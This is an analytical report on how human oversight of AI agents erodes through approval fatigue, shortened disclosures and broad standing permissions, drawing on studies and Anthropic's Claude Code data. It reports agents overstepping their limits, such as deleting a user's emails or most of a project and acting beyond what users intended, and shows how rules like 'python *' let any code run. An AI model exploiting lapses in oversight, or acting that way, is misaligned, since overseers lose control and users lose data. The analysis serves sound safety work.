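# How routine weakens AI safeguards: shortened disclosures, dropped confirmations and unused escalation rules

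## Three safeguards and what it means for them to erode

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it do things such as run code, send email, change files or make payments. Organisations that use agents usually set rules to keep some control over them. The agent may have to state what it is about to do, ask a person before it takes certain steps, and pass some cases to someone more senior. The written rules can stay the same for months while people and software follow them less and less. The statements get shorter, the reviewer approves without reading, and nobody refers cases to senior staff. This gradual weakening, or erosion, is easy to miss because no document records it.

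### The agent and the people around it

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through one of its tools, observes the result and repeats. The model only produces output such as text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that output into actions and passes the results back as new input. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it, so it is the natural place to enforce a rule.

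The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its instructions. The reviewer reads the agent's requests and decides whether to approve them. In a large firm these may be different departments, but often the reviewer is the person using the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, see a problem in that double role because the person who wants the task finished must also keep stopping to judge whether each step is safe.

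Take a small company whose agent reads the shared inbox and pays suppliers. The company is the operator, and it has given the agent three rules:

- Before each payment, state the payee, the amount and the source, meaning the invoice or message on which the payment rests.
- Ask before paying a new payee or deleting mail.
- Refer any change of bank details to the finance director.

The office manager answers the agent's everyday requests. The finance director decides the cases that come up under the last rule.

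### What each safeguard is for

A **disclosure** is information a system must give a user or reviewer about itself, its planned action, its finished work or its limits, such as the statement of payee, amount and source. It keeps people from acting on false assumptions. An office manager who sees that a payment is based on a single email, with no matching order, has a reason to check it further. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that a company tell outsiders who deal with its agent that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and decide, how it uses their data, and which person to contact if it malfunctions.

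A disclosure helps only if someone reads and understands it, and length makes that less likely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that some had stopped reviewing what their agents showed them because of time pressure, fatigue or sheer volume. They still wanted a lasting record and a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. In its May 2026 revision, IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, instead of long logs or raw data. Even a good disclosure therefore leaves out some detail to stay readable, and it is hard to say at what point shortening it further makes it worse.

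In a **confirmation request**, the system asks a person to approve or refuse a specific action before taking it. This guards against serious or irreversible mistakes, such as a wrong payment, which a log entry can only help investigate after the money has gone. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, for irreversible actions such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments, and for unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. The example company is less strict. It lets its agent write emails and pay known suppliers without asking, because the agent would be of little use if a person had to approve every email and invoice. The rule on deleting mail addresses a real risk. Reid and colleagues mention that Meta's alignment director watched her own agent delete all her emails.

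An **escalation rule** requires the system or the usual reviewer to pass certain cases to a person or body with more authority. It is meant to stop people from deciding cases without the authority or knowledge to do so. For example, fraudsters often divert a supplier's payments by sending new bank details in an email that looks genuine, and an office manager with forty messages to clear is badly placed to judge whether it is. IMDA counts skipping a required escalation as an "unauthorised action", a category that also covers an agent acting outside its permitted scope. It makes boards, executives and department heads responsible for setting escalation processes, though they may be several steps away from the people who have to use them.

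### Written, enforced and practised

A safeguard is *written* when a policy, a contract or an instruction to the agent requires it. It is *enforced* when software blocks the action unless the required step has happened. It is *practised* when the agent and the people around it carry it out with the attention the rule assumes.

An instruction in the agent's prompt is a written rule, even though typing "ask before paying a new payee" into a settings page feels like programming. The model may nearly always follow the instruction, but nothing stops it when it doesn't. IMDA advises operators to prefer system-level limits, especially for riskier actions. Instead of telling an agent not to use a tool, they can block the tool or make it read-only. In the example, enforcement would mean a payment tool that rejects any unfamiliar account number until the office manager has approved it. Software can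 also determine what happens when nobody answers, and IMDA recommends refusing the action by default.

Enforcing a safeguard in software does not guarantee that people practice it. The payment tool can require a click, but it can't make the office manager open the invoice. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that having an overseer present does not ensure reliable oversight. People may also practice a safeguard that no software enforces, as when a careful finance director phones every supplier who changes banks.

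Financial auditors have worked with a similar distinction for years. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, the auditor tests a control's design and its operation separately. To test the design, the auditor checks whether the control would prevent or detect material errors if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. To test the operation, the auditor checks whether people do operate it that way and have that competence and authority. Asking people gives the weakest evidence and is never enough alone. Watching them work gives stronger evidence, followed by inspecting documents and then performing the control again. For the payments agent, repeating the check on twenty payees the office manager has approved would give stronger evidence than asking her whether she checks new payees.

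### What counts as erosion

A safeguard erodes when practice moves further from the written rule over time without anyone deciding to change it, as when people skip a check a little more often each month. A single lapse is not erosion. The PCAOB likewise accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time.

In the example company, the safeguards might erode like this. On day 1 the agent announces that it will pay Harlow Packaging £1,840 against invoice 2207, which came by email on Monday and matches an order in the accounts. By day 90 the announcement is "weekly supplier run, £11,300". For the first new payee, the office manager opens the invoice, looks up the firm and asks the colleague who ordered the goods. Three months later she approves new payees from her phone in seconds. The agent used to ask before deleting any mail, but now it deletes old newsletters without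 asking, and it has also deleted a folder that somebody wanted. When a supplier first changed banks, the finance director called to check, using a number from the original contract. For the latest change, the new details went into the payment system without a call, because the director had been slow to answer and the office manager had started handling these messages herself. Nobody has changed the policy, which still contains all three rules.

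Openly deciding to relax a rule is different from letting it erode. If the finance director reviews two months of payments and agrees in writing that the agent may pay new payees up to £200 without asking, practice becomes weaker, but the policy changes with it. Someone has weighed the change and can explain or reverse it. Tencent offers this kind of choice in its coding agent, CodeBuddy, according to a case study that IMDA published. A user or organisation can set looser permissions for an internal documentation site and stricter ones for a project with access to live systems. The distinction is less clear when a hurried reviewer ticks a box that permanently stops a whole class of questions, because the reviewer made a decision, but hardly one to abolish the rule.

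Unlike erosion, an attack is deliberate. A forged invoice with hidden instructions for the agent is an attempt to get around the safeguards, and it can succeed even when everyone still follows them. In practice the two problems overlap, because a forger benefits most when a reviewer has stopped reading.

Other safeguards never worked. The PCAOB calls this a deficiency in design: a necessary control is missing, or an existing control would miss its objective even if everyone operated it as designed. Agents easily produce such gaps. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can respect every permission boundary and still go beyond what its user intended. The payments agent could reply to a supplier and accept a price rise without breaking any of its three rules, so even the most diligent checks on day 1 would not have caught it.

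A deficiency in operation is closer to erosion. The design is sound, but people do not carry it out, or those who do lack the authority or competence to do it properly. But this category also includes checks that nobody ever performed and checks by someone who never understood what they were approving. Erosion requires an earlier period in which the safeguard worked, so an operator that kept no record of the first weeks may be unable to tell whether the safeguard eroded or never worked. The model audit report in PCAOB's standard includes a warning that "the degree of compliance with the policies or procedures may deteriorate" after the audit.

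### Why a good record is ambiguous

By day 90 the company may not have made a single wrong payment. That would happen if the agent rarely erred and the office manager caught its few errors, but it could also happen if she had checked nothing for weeks and no bad request had yet arrived.

A rough calculation shows how little the record helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose that the office manager receives 300 requests in 90 days, and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a loss if she approves it. If she stops none of the bad ones, the chance of a quarter without loss is 0.998 to the power of 300, or about 55%. If her catch rate, the share of harmful or rule-breaking requests that she stops, is 90%, the chance is about 94%. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should, after a quarter without loss, believe there is about a 63% chance that she is the careful reviewer.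 If only 1 request in 5,000 is bad, a quarter without loss raises that chance from 50% to only about 51%, so a safer agent's record provides less evidence about the person checking it.

Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors judge the severity of a deficiency by how likely the controls are to fail and how large the resulting error could be, whether or not an error has occurred. Reid and colleagues likewise observe that people who oversee agents can be overwhelmed long before any particular failure gets past them.

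Approval figures have the same weakness as loss figures. IMDA advises operators to track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rate may mean rubber-stamping, and short response times may mean fatigue or too much trust in the machine. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a decline in disagreement, which could reflect growing acquiescence rather than a better agent. These are reasonable warning signs, but neither source offers a threshold, and a general one is hard to imagine because a good reviewer of a good agent should also reject very little.

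Users' own accounts indicate that the worse explanation is sometimes right. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, and the study concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. These accounts cannot show how common the habit is or how many bad requests it lets through. To measure that, researchers need requests whose right answer is known beforehand.

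### Where erosion can occur

All three safeguards rely on a reviewer who pays attention, and they erode when that attention lapses. The office manager's two-second approvals are an example, and they could happen even if the agent behaves exactly as it did on day 1.

Safeguards can also erode through changes in the AI system, even when the reviewer stays as alert as ever. The agent may lose an instruction during a long session or shorten its disclosures until they no longer help. Lapses by the agent and the reviewer can also make each other worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them. Approvals from tired reviewers would then reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. They infer this risk from how developers train models and have not measured it in a deployed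 agent.

The organisation around both comes last because its influence takes longest to appear. It decides how many requests one person must handle, whether anyone counts checks as well as payments, and what happens to an office manager who delays a supplier's payment to ask the finance director a question.

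## How repeated approval turns review into a reflex

The office manager who approves new payees in seconds probably never decided to stop reading the requests. She answered a long run of them, nearly all harmless, and each one made careful reading seem a little less worthwhile. Losing attention after answering many similar confirmation requests is usually called approval fatigue. The term is slightly misleading, because it can affect even a well-rested reviewer. She may have learned that reading rarely turns up a problem, or she may no longer take in a message she has seen a hundred times.

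### From the first request to the hundredth

When the agent first asks the office manager to approve a new payee, she doesn't know how reliable it is, so she makes every check she can. This takes ten minutes and finds nothing, and the next few requests go the same way. After a while she stops asking the colleague who ordered the goods, because that is the slowest step, and nothing bad happens. Later she opens the invoice only when the amount looks odd, and eventually she reads only the name. Because almost every request is harmless, any shortcut will seem to work, even approving every request without checking it.

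She also has an incentive to approve requests without reading them closely. Each careful reading immediately delays her own work and keeps a supplier waiting, and if she finds nothing wrong, she has nothing to show for it. If she misses a bad request, she may not find out for weeks, if ever, and until then she remembers it as another harmless approval.

Software developers can go through these stages much faster, because a coding agent may ask for approval before running each command. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

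### The reviewer's calculation

A reviewer who thought only of her own time could treat each request as a small bet. Reading it pays if

q × d × L > c

Here q is her estimate of the chance that the request is harmful, d is the chance that she would notice the harm if she read the request, L is her loss if a harmful request goes through, and c is the effort of reading. The left side is the loss she can expect to avoid by reading.

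She has to estimate q from experience. After n requests, all harmless, a simple estimate is 1/(n + 2), which comes from Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that she starts by considering every rate of harmful requests from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless requests in a row is (1 − p) to the power n. Averaging all the possible rates, each weighted by that chance, gives 1/(n + 2). She gets the same answer if she imagines that she had already seen one harmful and one harmless request, and calculates the share that were harmful. Her estimate is 1/2 before the first real request, 1/10 after eight and 1/100 after 98. It never reaches zero, because no run of harmless requests can prove that the next one is safe.

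Suppose that reading a request takes 10 seconds, that she would notice 80% of harmful requests, and that a missed one would take her an hour to clear up. Reading then saves time on average as long as q, her estimate of the chance that a request is harmful, is greater than 10 / (0.8 × 3,600), or 1/288. Her estimate falls to that level after 286 harmless requests. A developer who answers 60 requests a day reaches that point within five days. The office manager, with 300 requests in 90 days, reaches it shortly before the end of the quarter.

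The reviewer can also glance at a request before approving it. If a three-second glance would catch 30% of harmful requests, careful reading is her best choice for about the first 255 requests, glancing is best from then until about request 358, and approving without looking is best after that. The gradual slide from reading to glancing to blind approval is therefore roughly what a self-interested reviewer would choose if she calculated correctly.

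The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Someone who initially expects 1 harmful request in 100, as firmly as if she had already seen 100 requests, stops reading after 188 harmless requests instead of 286. The choice of L matters even more, because L leaves out losses that other people bear. A payment to a fraudster might mean an awkward hour for the office manager and a loss equivalent to 40 hours' work for the company. With L at 40 hours, reading is worthwhile for about the first 11,500 harmless requests, so the company would want her to keep reading about 40 times longer than her own interest justifies. Customers and suppliers may lose money too, and both she and the company might leave that out.

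Reviewers don't actually do this calculation, and it simplifies how a sensible reviewer would think. It treats all requests alike, whereas people distinguish between kinds of request. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This extra scrutiny protects them less when a dangerous request looks routine, and a competent forger will try to make it look that way. A long record of harmless requests is also poor evidence about an attacker who has not yet tried anything.

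### An experiment with 1,053 testers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement from the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a direct test of reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. As they worked, they answered the agent's permission prompts, or confirmation requests. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so an approval could do no damage.

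The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also put the same commands to its automated reviewer, a separate program that allows or blocks the agent's actions without asking the user. It blocked 937, or 89%. In 800 cases the automated reviewer blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that the automated reviewer allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

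| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, only 6 more than the automated reviewer alone. That raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). Some commands were presumably hard for both to recognise. An attentive specialist might have added far more catches, but an operator that relies on ordinary users clicking through prompts does not have one.

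Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so repetition within the session cannot explain most of the failures. Some testers may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in other work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

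Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use of Claude Code. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites 93% for the same product. A high approval rate proves little by itself, but Anthropic compares it with how users respond when Claude presents a plan for a whole task. They reject 39% of those plans, so they are evidently able to read what Claude proposes and object to it.

The contrast is harder to interpret than it looks, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a sensible plan isn't what they wanted. Still, the difference fits the reviewer's calculation well. Users object to about two plans in five, so reading a plan is often useful, and working on the wrong plan wastes their own time. They seldom have either reason to read a single command.

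### Weaknesses of the experiment

The testers worked on artificial projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so their L in the reviewer's calculation was close to zero, apart from any concern about their standing with the vendor. That probably made them less careful than developers working on their own code, while knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Nobody can tell from the published figures which effect was stronger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the catch rate in a real company.

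Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. People who click quickly get through more prompts in a session, so they may have made up more of the late group. If so, that group was less careful from the start, and the figures overstate how much any one person declined.

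Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish. The experiment appeared in the announcement that made automated review the default for many users, and a low human score helps to justify that change. To its credit, the company published the counts used in the table above. But it does not say how many harmless commands either reviewer blocked, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

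Anthropic found a similar pattern in real projects. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those in which users approved actions manually contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The comparison is limited because a model graded the harm and users chose which kind of review to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

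*Let the Agent Do It?* provides some further support. It describes an experiment by a researcher named Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions under different approval systems. In most cases where the agent overreached, a person had explicitly approved the action.

### What developers report and what they miss

Two studies from October 2026 look at approval from the reviewer's side. One, *Let the Agent Do It?*, draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher because the answers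 were self-reported. The answers are also not fully consistent, since 70% said they paid close attention to permissions but only about 48% said they read the requests carefully.

The reasons people gave closely match the terms of the calculation. Nearly a third paid less attention once the agent had performed reliably several times, which corresponds to a falling q. A deadline raises c, and one interviewee with three hours to deliver said he was not going to read anything. Another had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, so q can also rise when the reviewer has not been harmed. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and the sample may over-represent people with strong views on permissions. The percentages are therefore better evidence that people are familiar with these habits than that the habits are common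 or rare.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people work with known defects, which let them compare participants' beliefs with their results. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In a laboratory, they then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent.

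In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed a check that the participant could see. In the other two, the code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

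In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required test, but often their checks could not have exposed the problem. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

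These people were reviewing finished code, so the 39% does not apply directly to permission prompts, but it suggests that the 80% assumed for d in the worked example is too high. With d at 39% and all else unchanged, reading stops being worthwhile after about 138 harmless requests. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. Rarity could not have caused the misses, since four of the six tasks contained some kind of defect.

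Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how long a visible failure keeps people alert. When a hidden defect came right after a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

If it holds up, it counts against the idea that reviewers simply weigh costs and probabilities. Suppose the office manager has seen 286 harmless requests and the next one does visible damage. Under the same rule, her estimate of q doubles to 2/289, and reading is worthwhile again for another 287 harmless requests. In the laboratory, a single success seems to have undone most of the effect. Feedback may have had a more lasting benefit. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and in the next round they fixed 51% of hidden defects,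 up from 28%. They had also had more practice by then, which may explain part of the gain.

### Rare dangers and familiar messages

Psychologists had studied both rare dangers and repeated messages long before anyone had to supervise an AI agent. In a typical experiment on rarity, people look at a series of pictures, such as simulated luggage scans or scattered letters, and say whether each contains a target, while the experimenter varies how often one appears. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe's group and others, the share of targets that people miss has risen from 10% to 30 or 40% when the only change was that targets became rare. Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2005 with the paper *Rare items often missed in visual searches*.

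People could miss rare targets because they see less well or because they become more reluctant to report what they see. To separate these explanations, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where about half the pictures contained a target with one where 30% or fewer did, most often 2 to 5%. People's ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed, with an average difference of 0.13 standard deviations that could easily be chance. But when targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, by 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large shift. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower.

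A reviewer with the same tendency might approve an odd request even after looking at it, because odd requests have always been fine. Telling people after every picture whether they were right made the shift larger, probably because it kept reminding them how rare targets were. Caruso and colleagues note that laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overestimate the problem for workplaces where people seldom get any. The office manager is somewhere in between, because each uneventful approval looks like confirmation that she was right, but she may never learn about her mistakes.

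Targets can be far rarer than in most of these experiments. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes psychologist Stephen Mitroff's study of a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent that makes one harmful request in 5,000 is well below that lower threshold. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planting known targets among the ordinary pictures can help, though mainly with spotting the kinds of target planted.

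Rarity explains why a reviewer who looks at a request may not refuse it, while habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring, explains why the reviewer looks less in the first place. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. A calculated trade-off cannot explain so early a drop, because after a single harmless request the reviewer's estimate of q is still one in three.

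In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed the effect over longer periods. They scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes as they looked at 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

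The same researchers then tested behaviour by having 102 students choose and install apps on their own Android phones for three weeks, from a store the researchers had secretly built. The students were told to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on the four. They saw fewer than five permission warnings per weekday. At the start, they refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%.

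The rarity of risky apps cannot explain this decline, because they accounted for more than a third of the warnings. Ignorance and volume cannot explain it either, given the quiz and the handful of warnings per day. An earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues cite is closer to Anthropic's design. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed online workers the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a later experiment by the same group, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by two thirds.

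The app-store experiment also gives a rough idea of how much of the decline came from repeating the same warning design. Refusals fell by 32 percentage points among students who always saw the same design and by 11 points among those who saw changing ones. Changing the design therefore prevented about two thirds of the fall. The rest may have had more to do with experience, since students who installed a risky app despite a warning found that nothing happened to their photos or credit card.

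## How one-off permissions become standing ones

A standing permission is an approval that also covers future actions, so the system no longer requests approval for them. People often grant one while responding to a request about a single action, when they mainly want to get on with their work. Even a reviewer who approves requests without reading them might notice an odd one, but under a standing permission she no longer receives them.

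### From a single yes to a saved rule

Claude Code lets users turn a one-off permission into a standing one, according to Anthropic's documentation. When the agent asks to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`, the user can answer yes, no, or "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". If she chooses the last, Claude Code saves a rule and applies it in every later session in that project. The asterisk matches any text, so the rule also covers additions to the command that she has never seen. Permission to edit files, however, lapses at the end of the session.

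A small change to a permission rule can greatly expand what an agent may do. `git log *` lets the agent look through a project's history, while `git *` allows every git command, including ones that discard work. Some programs exist to run other programs, so a rule for `devbox run *` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, an attempt to delete everything in the current folder. Claude Code partly guards against such accidents by offering "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow, but users can write broader rules themselves.

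Even a prompt that names the permission may not make clear how much it allows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a dense line of code and included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the user can change.

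Software can also infer a standing permission from past behaviour. Some researchers have proposed systems that predict a user's future answers from earlier ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as consent to future actions. Anthropic's automated reviewer sometimes makes a similar mistake. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the program had identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier request or approval as consent, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

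Users can also turn off all permission prompts at once, which developers call "YOLO mode". Anthropic advises using its version, bypassPermissions, only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. Rigid restrictions can lead people to use such settings. Zhong and colleagues describe someone who switched off delete protection in Cursor, another coding tool, so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

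### Why allowing Python allows almost anything

A developer whose agent keeps writing small Python scripts to add up sales figures may tire of approving them and write a rule that allows `python *`. Python carries out whatever instructions a script contains, so the rule allows any script, including one the agent wrote a minute earlier. It allows `python cleanup.py` just as it allows `python totals.py`, even if `cleanup.py` deletes her home folder or sends her passwords to a stranger.

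Forbidding `rm`, the usual delete command, doesn't solve the problem, because a script can delete files with Python's own function, `os.remove`. She can't rely on rules that protect particular files either, because Anthropic warns that they don't apply to a script that opens the files itself. To stop that, she would need a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what any program can reach.

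### How many users have such rules

According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June had written at least one rule by hand to let shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which is practically the same thing. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

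The 5% and 43% may be shares of all active users, in which case 48% of active users had in effect allowed everything, or shares of only those with a handwritten rule, in which case about 24% of active users had. The data do not show how many of these people worked in isolated environments, where a broad rule does little harm.

Part of the growth may come from accumulating permissions. A saved rule remains until someone deletes it, and anyone who has ever clicked "don't ask again" is permanently counted in the 62%. These shares can therefore rise even if users are no more permissive than they were last month. The accumulation is still a problem for operators, because a permission that someone granted in a hurry in March still works in June.

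When Claude Code uses its automated reviewer, it suspends permission rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code but leaves them in the settings file. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A developer who returns to manual approval to follow that advice could reactivate an old `python *` rule, and the Python commands she meant to check would run without a prompt.

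People appear more cautious when they set rules before the work begins. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 35 people from outside the software industry to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for 10. They had not yet faced a long run of prompts, which may explain much of the contrast with Claude Code users, although developers may also be more comfortable with agents.

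The few "allow" rules still let through 15 actions that went beyond the assigned task, with no prompt. Because the categories were broad, permission to spend money covered both an airport ride the task required and a $25 lounge pass outside the task.

Choosing "ask" gave limited protection, because participants approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that these rules sent back to them. The rule-setting group blocked 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% in a group that decided on each action individually. Yan assigned some of the rule-setting group without randomisation, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap.

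### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from the software site GitHub, to find out what goes wrong when agents have access to people's files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the others demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness.

The researchers identified user review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its actions automatically, and in 31, the user had seen a prompt that did not make clear what the command would do, so six reports must have involved both problems. Asking more often might have helped some of the 80, but it would have done little for users who could not tell what they were approving. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what is in the script.

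Automatic approval featured in 28% of the damage reports, but 25% of Claude Code sessions started with prompts bypassed, so those sessions would account for about a quarter of the damage even if they were no more dangerous than others. These figures therefore do not show that automatic approval makes damage more likely. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and a longer period, and people are more likely to publicise dramatic losses. Problems with user review also contributed to fewer reports than the model's own mistakes (168) or failures in the harness (218).

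The reports are more informative about how bad the damage can be. In 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the files, the user permanently lost some or all of the data.

### The argument that users have learned to supervise better

Users can drop confirmations without giving up control. An experienced user may have learned which actions are safe and found a better way to supervise the rest. The best evidence for this view is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which compared Claude Code sessions by the user's experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

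More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They interrupted around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

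The agent also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. A user who has switched off the prompts may therefore still get some questions, and these are perhaps more useful than the prompts were.

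Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Among 998,481 actions sampled from other companies' use of the model, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic concludes that requiring human approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The low catch rate in its later experiment with testers strengthens this argument, because approving requests by reflex provides very little protection.

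The February study has several limits. It covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been more permissive from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the product's default settings steer beginners towards approving each action. Claude itself classified the reasons for stops and interruptions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions. Nearly all the Claude Code work was programming, where people can test the result before using it.

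Users' reasons for interrupting also weaken the case. In 32% of interruptions, the user wanted to correct the agent or supply technical context. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the rise from 5% to 9% is mainly evidence that people steer the agent. The news site The Decoder interpreted the same figures more cautiously in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, writing in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

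### What an interruption can prevent

Interrupting an agent works well against mistakes that happen slowly and can be undone. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Someone watching the edits could have stopped it early and restored the files.

A simple comparison shows when watching is better than approving. Let a be the chance that a reviewer would refuse a harmful action if asked. Let s be the share of harmful actions that are slow or reversible enough for an interruption to prevent lasting damage, and w the chance that the user notices one of these in time. Replacing approval with watching prevents more harm if

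w × s > a

Suppose a reviewer asked to approve each action would refuse only 13.6% of harmful ones, as in Anthropic's experiment, and an interruption could prevent half of the damage. For watching to work as well as approval, she would have to notice just over 27% of the preventable cases, which an attentive developer might well manage. If she would have refused 60% when asked, watching can't match approval, because even perfect attention would prevent only 50% of the damage. When an interruption can't prevent any damage, even a careless approval step is better than watching.

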